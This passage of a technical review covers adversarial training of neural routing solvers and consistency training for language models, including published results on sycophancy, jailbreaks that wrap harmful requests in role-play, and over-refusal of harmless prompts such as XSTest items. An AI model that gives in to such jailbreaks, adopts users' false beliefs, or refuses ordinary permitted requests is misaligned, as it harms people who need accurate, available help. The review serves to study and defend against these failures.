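| Collaborative Neural Framework | 3 | 0.118% | 0.217% |

The 0.243% for three plainly trained copies comes from attacks on those copies, while the 0.295% in the earlier comparison with TRS comes from maps designed to fool the original POMO.

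With the same number of models, the framework more than halved the gap on unaltered maps and lowered the gap on attacked maps by about a tenth. It also did better than the original POMO on unaltered maps, although POMO had only one model. TRS did better than the framework on unaltered maps but worse under attack.

Plain adversarial training used only attacked maps, while the framework also trained on unaltered ones. Some of the framework's advantage on unaltered maps may therefore come from continuing to train on them, which doesn't require a router or several models.

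In their ablations, Zhou and colleagues found that removing either the attack on the best copy or the router made results worse, and that the router mattered more. Adding more copies improved results further, but they settled on three to limit computation.

Training the framework took about 85 hours, compared with 32 for three plainly trained copies, so Zhou and colleagues also ran plain adversarial training for as long as the framework. With the extra time, plain adversarial training's gap on unaltered maps fell only from 0.255% to 0.246%, and its gap on attacked maps was 0.278%. Longer training alone therefore doesn't explain the framework's results.

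The framework also applies to vehicle routing with limited capacity, but it recovers performance on unaltered instances less consistently there. With 200 customers, it didn't have the lowest gap on those instances. Anyone using it for larger delivery problems should check that performance on unaltered instances hasn't dropped.

### How much comes from taking the best of three tours

Keeping the shortest of three models' tours never gives a longer tour than using one of those models alone, even if the models learned nothing from each other. Going from one adversarially trained model to three reduced the gap on unaltered maps from 0.365% to 0.255%, a little under half of the total improvement to 0.118%. On attacked maps, adding the two models accounts for most of the improvement.

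Letting one model make more attempts also helps. In the vehicle routing tests by Jian and colleagues, POMO's gap with 100 customers fell from 2.11% to 1.61% when the program also tried rotated and mirrored versions of each map. The original POMO's 0.144% gap on unaltered maps is close to what its developers reported with many attempts per map, so each copy in the framework had probably made many attempts already. Further attempts usually bring smaller gains.

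Grinsztajn, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2022), in *Winner Takes It All*, studied the value of using several models when there are no attacks. Their method, Poppy, starts with a trained POMO-style solver and copies its decoder, the part that chooses the next city. All the decoders share one encoder, the larger part that processes the map. Every decoder builds a tour for each training map, but only the decoder with the shortest tour learns from that map.

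They derived this rule from the aim of making the best tour in the group as short as possible. Write τ₁ for the shortest tour, c₁ for its length and c₂ for the length of the second-shortest tour. If p₁ is the probability that the best decoder gave to its own tour, that decoder moves its weights along

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c_2-c_1)\,\nabla\log p_1(\tau_1)\big]$$

If four decoders find tours of length 8.0, 8.1, 8.6 and 9.0, only the first one learns. Its credit is 0.1, because without it the program would have returned the tour of length 8.1. For their main results, Grinsztajn and colleagues still trained only the winner but compared it with POMO's average instead of the runner-up.

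The table shows gaps on ordinary problems with 100 cities or customers. The plain group has the same design as Poppy, but each of its decoders trains on every map.

| Method | Travelling salesman | Vehicle routing |
|---|---|---|
| POMO | 0.41% | 2.00% |
| POMO, many random attempts | 0.27% (16 attempts) | 1.31% (32 attempts) |
| Plain group of decoders | 0.33% (16 decoders) | 1.36% (32 decoders) |
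| Poppy, 4 decoders | 0.15% | 1.54% |
| Poppy, largest group | 0.07% (16 decoders) | 1.06% (32 decoders) |

On travelling salesman maps, the plain group of 16 decoders lowered POMO's gap by about a fifth. The Collaborative Neural Framework improved on the original POMO by about the same proportion on unaltered maps. Its lead over a single POMO could therefore come mostly from having more models, although it used only three and the two experiments differ in other ways. Sampling one model 16 times did even better than the plain group of 16.

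On the travelling salesman problem, four specialised decoders had less than half the gap of 16 plain ones. As the specialised group grew, its average decoder got worse on a random map, but the best tour from the group got shorter. Scoring each decoder separately would therefore not measure how well the group performs together.

Grinsztajn and colleagues explain this with a choice between three paths. One always gives a reward of 2. The other two lead through a maze, one to a high reward and the other to a low one, with an average of 1.5. A single solver that can't work out the maze in advance should take the safe path. Two solvers can each take a different path through the maze, so one of them always gets the high reward. Similarly, a single routing solver may have to compromise between ordinary and attacked maps, while one copy in a group can do well on ordinary maps as the others handle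 the attacked ones.

### Is the network too small?

One explanation for the trade-off is that POMO's network is too small to represent good choices for both kinds of map. Three models together have three times as many weights as one, so their better results seem to support this.

Zhou and colleagues also adversarially trained one larger model, which had gaps of 0.335% on unaltered maps and 0.406% on attacked ones. Its gap on unaltered maps was only slightly smaller than the ordinary-sized model's 0.365%, and its gaps on both kinds of map were larger than those of three copies of the ordinary-sized model.

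Poppy provides similar evidence without attacks. Its specialised group of 16 decoders has a gap of 0.07%, compared with 0.33% for a plain group of 16 with the same number of weights. The difference comes from how training divides the maps among the decoders. So extra weights alone don't seem to be enough, at least with the usual training methods.

This doesn't rule out a lack of capacity. A larger network may be able to represent a better solver that reinforcement learning fails to find, and one larger model is little evidence about other networks. Still, the results fit better with two other problems, that the solver has to commit to one policy and that it trains on the wrong mixture of maps. Either can cause a trade-off even in a large enough network.

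### Why a trade-off doesn't contradict the proofs

Zhou and colleagues agree with Geisler and colleagues that accuracy and robustness needn't conflict under sound perturbations. Their attacks don't come with a known answer, but Zhou and colleagues still compare each tour with the best tour for the altered map. A perfect solver would therefore have a gap of zero on both the original and altered maps.

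POMO is an imperfect solver with or without adversarial training, so a better solver might avoid the trade-off measured between the two versions.

Imperfect solvers don't always have to make this trade either. Geisler and colleagues tested adversarial training on NeuroSAT, a neural network that predicts whether a logical formula has a solution. They trained it in the usual way for 60 passes through the data, then added ten more passes in which they attacked 5% of the formulas. For comparison, they trained another network on 10% more data, with no attacks. The table shows the accuracy of each.

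| Test formulas | Ordinary training | More ordinary data | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 variables | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 10 to 40 variables, attacked | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| 50 to 100 variables | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| 50 to 100 variables, attacked | 39.4% | 37.9% | 44.4% |
| SATLIB, a public collection | 66.1% | 66.2% | 63.7% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on both ordinary and attacked formulas, except on SATLIB, where results varied a lot between runs. Attacks still succeeded almost half the time, even on the smaller formulas. So a solver can improve on both kinds of formula well before it has the capacity the proof assumes.

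The gentle training mixture may explain why. Geisler and colleagues found that severe attacks made NeuroSAT worse, so on formulas with a solution they let the attack change only 1% of the literals in training, compared with 5% in testing. Zhou and colleagues' plain adversarial training used only attacked maps, and their attacks could move cities a long way. The problems and networks also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the mixture matters, but a smaller share of attacked maps is easy to try before training three models.

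### Later defences with one model

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the Collaborative Neural Framework. Later defences mostly train a single model on more varied instances, which avoids running several models on every new map.

Liu and colleagues trained solvers for problems with several objectives on a balanced mixture of ordinary and attacked instances. On ordinary maps with 150 cities and two objectives, this reduced the hypervolume gap of the solver PMOCO from 1.69% to 0.81%. With 200 cities, the gap only fell from 2.29% to 2.17%. The defended solver took 57 seconds to run on 200 maps of 150 cities, compared with 55 for the original. As with CNH, the extra training rounds may hide a loss of performance on ordinary instances.

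Li, Bae and colleagues changed the source of the training maps instead. On maps of 50 cities drawn from a mixture of clusters, the average gap was 9.10% after hardness-adaptive training and 5.70% after training on their generated maps. On the worst 1% of these maps, the gap fell from 220.26% to 69.61%, which is still very poor. Their main tests don't include the uniformly random maps on which the solver first trained, so we can't tell whether the solver got worse on those.

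Newer solvers may also need less repair than POMO. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) compares several solvers on vehicle routing problems with different layouts. On clustered problems with 1,000 customers, POMO's gap was 265.92%, compared with 10.84% for LEHD and 10.77% for L2C-Insert, both newer solvers. These problems differ from ordinary training maps in size and layout, but nobody chose them to fool a particular solver, so they don't measure robustness to attack. Still, the results suggest trying a newer solver first and measuring its gaps on both ordinary and attacked maps before using three copies.

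## Apply the same test to language models

A chat model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, much as POMO builds a tour one city at a time. Changing one word of the prompt changes the probabilities of all the tokens that follow. Whether the reply should change depends on the word. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, and the model should explain how. The reply should stay the same if "stop" replaces "kill", but the model should refuse if "person" replaces "Python process".

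### One pair to train on and one to leave out

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) gives an example where the output should stay the same. The prompt asks what 2 + 2 makes, with the options (A) 5 and (B) 4, and in the altered version the user adds that they like answer A. If the model gives B a probability of 0.9 without the remark and 0.4 with it, the penalty, which is the KL divergence between the two outputs, is 0.55. The user's preference doesn't change the correct answer, so the model should give B a probability of 0.9 both times, which would reduce the penalty to zero.

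The two prompts about killing come from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a model refuses the one about the Python process with a probability of 0.02 and the one about the person with a probability of 0.98. It almost certainly responds correctly to both, but the divergence is 3.74, nearly seven times the penalty for the arithmetic question. Training can remove this penalty by teaching the model to help with the harmful prompt or to refuse the harmless one, depending on which response is the target. Refusing the harmless prompt is an over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (2024) defines as refusing to help even though a safe and plausible answer is possible.

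### From shifted embeddings to altered prompts

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which a gradient search can shift slightly even though it can't make such a small change to the word itself. *SMART* (2019) used these shifts to bring a TRADES-type term into language processing while adapting a large pretrained model to a new task. A second term compares the outputs of an older and a newer version of the model on the same input, to keep each update from changing them too abruptly.

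SMART was designed to reduce overfitting, and it improved results on several standard benchmarks of language understanding. Its consistency term raised ordinary accuracy, as virtual adversarial training did on images. A slightly shifted embedding usually doesn't belong to any other word, so the right answer rarely changes. With chat models the right answer may change, because the altered copies are prompts that someone could type.

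### Training a model to ignore hints

Language models often give the answer that a user suggests and then produce reasoning to support it. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tried to stop this without using correct answers. Their method, BCT, works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and save its reply, including any step-by-step reasoning.
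2. Add a hint to the question that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Train the model to give the saved reply to the question with the hint.

Write x for the plain question, x̃ for the question with the hint, θ₀ for the weights before training and y for the saved reply, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss is

$$L_{\text{BCT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \ln p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)\Big]$$

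Apart from a constant, this is the average KL divergence from the original model's replies on x to the new model's replies on x̃. BCT therefore resembles the consistency term in TRADES, but it keeps the output on the plain prompt fixed and alters prompts with templates instead of a search. BCT also has no cross-entropy term with a correct label, so if the original model answers the plain question wrongly, BCT trains the new model to repeat the mistake.

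Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. They then measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. As a control, they trained the same model on its own replies to plain questions. The last two individual rows of the table instead show how often the model changed its answer.

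| What the prompt contains | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| An example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The question "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Two options in swapped order | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained kinds | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The effect carried over to several kinds of hint that weren't in training. It hardly carried over to changes in the order of the options, where there is no extra text to ignore, and it didn't carry over to paraphrases. Across ten wordings of the same question, the entropy of the model's answers rose slightly after training, from 1.01 to 1.10 bits, and the control's did too.

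Accuracy on plain questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. The control fell to 61.1%, so the hints probably didn't cause the drop. Accuracy fell further, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes. A model that has learned to disregard users' mistakes gets these tasks wrong because the user wants the mistake kept in the output.

### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied BCT to four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They studied sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's false belief, and jailbreaks, which surround a harmful request with other text, such as a role-play, to get the model to answer it. The training target was always the model's own fresh reply to the plain prompt.

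They also introduced activation consistency training, or ACT, which compares the network's internal activity instead of its replies. With h for the activity at token position t and layer l, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ACT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x)-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\|^2$$

The average covers only the text that both prompts end with. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match all positions, training became unstable.

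Both methods reduced sycophancy with little or no loss of accuracy on plain questions. Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's wrong suggestion on 67.8% of questions before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT, and its accuracy on plain questions rose by one to two points. Gemini started higher, at 86.0%, and reached 89.2% with BCT, while its plain accuracy slipped from 90.3% to 89.1%. The source of the replies mattered more for Gemini, whose plain accuracy dropped to 66.4% when the targets came from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

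For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs where the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the refusal more likely and the model's original harmful reply less likely.

| Training | Successful attacks, ClearHarm | Successful attacks, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
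|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Replies from an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model then refused more than a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which imitate the style of jailbreaks. Part of the drop on XSTest may be chance because the figures come from only 86 prompts, but the drop on WildJailbreak is too large to be chance.

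Every target in this training was a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have fitted the data well. DPO has the same weakness and lost even more on WildJailbreak, so the problem isn't limited to consistency losses. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts with helpful replies would fix it, but they didn't test this. They also chose settings that gave strong protection, and milder settings reduced helpfulness less. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT cut successful ClearHarm attacks from 76.4% to 11.0% without changing the share of XSTest prompts answered.

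Some of the side effects come from training on saved replies. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model write its own reply to the altered prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, given only the plain prompt, scores each token of that reply. This swaps the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Averaged over three models, sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT-style training and to 8.1% with the new method. On gpt-oss-20b, BCT training against jailbreaks reduced accuracy on three general tests to below 10% and made over-refusals much more common. The new method stopped about as many attacks and preserved much more of the model's ability.

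Training a model for one kind of consistency can also affect unrelated behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes training Gemma-3-27B to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting its answers. BCT raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 49% to 87%, while three methods that match internal activity lowered it to between 34% and 39%. All four methods also made the model more sycophantic.

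### When the model should take the hint

The sycophancy tests so far score a model only on hints that point to a wrong answer, so a model that ignores every hint gets a perfect score. But users are sometimes right. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4, and then a user says the answer is B. If the user is right 50% of the time, the probabilities should not change. If the user is right 80% of the time, the odds for B become 0.4 × 0.8 to 0.6 × 0.2, or about 2.7 to 1, and the model should switch to B.

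The correct option is the same in both cases, so a model that keeps answering A isn't over-robust in the strict sense used for graphs. However, the best answer given the information available to the model has changed. A consistency term treats the added text as uninformative, which is wrong when the user is knowledgeable.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested how consistency training affects a model's response to correct hints. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with BCT, ACT and two other consistency methods. On questions that a model got wrong without a hint, they compared a hint at the correct option with a hint at another wrong option. Before training, the models followed either hint more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less often, with similar drops for each.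 Across the four methods, the drop for correct hints minus the drop for wrong hints ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points.

Gupta and colleagues then tried two ways of correcting the training targets. One version of BCT shifts the original answer probabilities towards the hinted option, as in the calculation above with 80%. The other uses the correct labels to decide when to trust the hint. They wanted the influence of correct hints to fall at most half as much as that of wrong ones. On Gemma, it fell 1.26 times as much with ordinary BCT, 1.45 times with shifted probabilities and 1.06 times with correct labels. Both changes also made the model less resistant to wrong hints. This may be because the hints in these tests don't show whether the user knows the answer, so when the model's original answer is wrong, it has little information for deciding whether to follow the hint.

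More capable models do react to such signs, but the two behaviours still tend to rise and fall together. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared four commercial models. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and that of a source described as trustworthy 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 looks better if we consider only the user's suggestions, but it also ignored most of the good advice. Telling a model not to be sycophantic also lowered both rates, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

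In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested separately how models respond to pressure and to evidence. In one test, the user questions a correct answer without giving a reason. In the other, the model has answered wrongly and receives a reference note that supports the correct answer. They trained four open models with DPO on one of these situations or on both. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points.

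| Dataset | Training data | Gives in to pressure | Corrects itself on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | Pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Fact checking | Evidence only | +4.2 | −12.5 |
| Fact checking | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | Pressure only | −25.9 | −18.3 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | Evidence only | +11.7 | +15.0 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 |

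On fact checking, adding examples where the answer should change removed almost all of the side effect. It didn't do this on arithmetic, where the model also became easier to pressure. These experiments used DPO instead of a consistency loss, so they are indirect evidence about BCT. They suggest that balanced data is worth trying but may not be enough.

Gupta and colleagues also mention a method by Qian Wang and others that rewards correct answers whether the hint is right or wrong, using equal numbers of right and wrong hints. This is the language-model equivalent of training a routing solver on the length of its tour. Language models trained with this method resisted wrong hints and performed as well as before when the hint was right.

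### Small edits that change the right answer

Hints don't change which option is correct, but other short edits do. A contrast set consists of test inputs that people have edited slightly, usually so that the correct label changes. Turning "a gripping film" into "a tedious film" makes a favourable review unfavourable, and a classifier that still labels it favourable is over-robust. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) examines 76 film reviews from such a set where the edit changed both the true label and a classifier's prediction. People had altered only about 15% of the words on average. An edit that changes few words can therefore still change the correct answer, just as a perturbation with a small ε could for handwritten digits.

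Röttger and colleagues took this design from a 2020 paper by Gardner and colleagues and applied it to refusals. They wrote 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as questions about killing time at an airport or building a weapon in the game Minecraft. They edited these slightly to produce 200 unsafe counterparts. In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. Without those instructions, it refused 14%.

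### Is over-refusal a form of over-robustness?

By Gosch and colleagues' definition, a language model's refusals are over-robust if it rightly refuses an unsafe prompt but also refuses the prompt's safe counterpart.

Röttger and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but we can nearly work it out for GPT-4. It fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts and refused all but one of the 200 unsafe ones. Each unsafe prompt has at most two safe counterparts, so at least 14 of the 16 full over-refusals fit the definition, because GPT-4 refused both prompts in the pair.

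A different experiment makes over-refusal look like the opposite problem, too much sensitivity to wording. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a less alarming synonym. The right reply stayed the same, but the refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 points in eight open models, including several from the recent Qwen3.5 family. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points.

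Reacting mainly to one word can cause both failures. A model that does this with "kill" refuses both the question about the Python process and the one about the person, although they call for different replies. It also changes its reply when the user replaces "kill" with "stop" in the Python question, even though the right reply stays the same. Röttger and colleagues call this "lexical overfitting". The model uses the alarming word as a clue, much as an image classifier might use the number of bright pixels to recognize a handwritten 8.

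Safety training is a likely source of such clues. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless phrases that happen to appear in harmful training prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that models trained on replies that only explained why a request was harmful refused fewer harmless prompts than models trained on replies that also contained a stock refusal.

None of these experiments directly tests whether a consistency term makes a model over-robust in its refusals. Irpan and colleagues come closest, but they report how many harmless prompts the model answered without pairing each with a harmful one. A direct test would edit each unsafe prompt that a model already refuses into a safe one, then compare how often the model refuses the safe versions before and after consistency training. It should also include a model trained on the same refusals without a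 consistency term, since DPO caused over-refusals too.

### Screening the training pairs

The procedure for choosing a training target applies here with little change, but someone has to decide for each pair whether the right replies match:

1. Show people, or models other than the one in training, each prompt on its own and ask for the right reply. Use the pair for consistency only if the replies agree. A model that compares the two prompts side by side is cheaper. *perturber* (2026), a tool that makes small edits to text, uses Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether the meaning has stayed the same. People should still check a sample, because a judge that overreacts to the word "kill" could pass the wrong pairs.
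2. Check that the reply to the unaltered prompt is good enough to copy. Irpan and colleagues did this by dropping harmful requests that the model didn't already refuse.
3. Keep the rejected pairs and train each prompt towards its own right reply. Otherwise the training data may contain nothing but refusals, or nothing but hints to ignore.
4. For over-refusals, pair two harmless wordings and use the helpful reply as the target for both. Training on hints didn't make GPT-3.5-Turbo more consistent across paraphrases, so the paraphrases themselves have to be in the data.
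5. Test on new pairs of both kinds, with correct as well as wrong hints and with hints in different places. For ACT on Llama, Gupta and colleagues found that most of the resistance to wrong hints disappeared when the hint came after the answer options instead of before them.

In the last step, a pair should count as correct only if both replies are right. Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. In the tests of *perturber*, swapping easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers but left its accuracy almost the same. Scoring by pair also gives no credit for a fixed habit. If each pair has one safe and one unsafe prompt, a model that refuses everything gets half the prompts right but none of the pairs.
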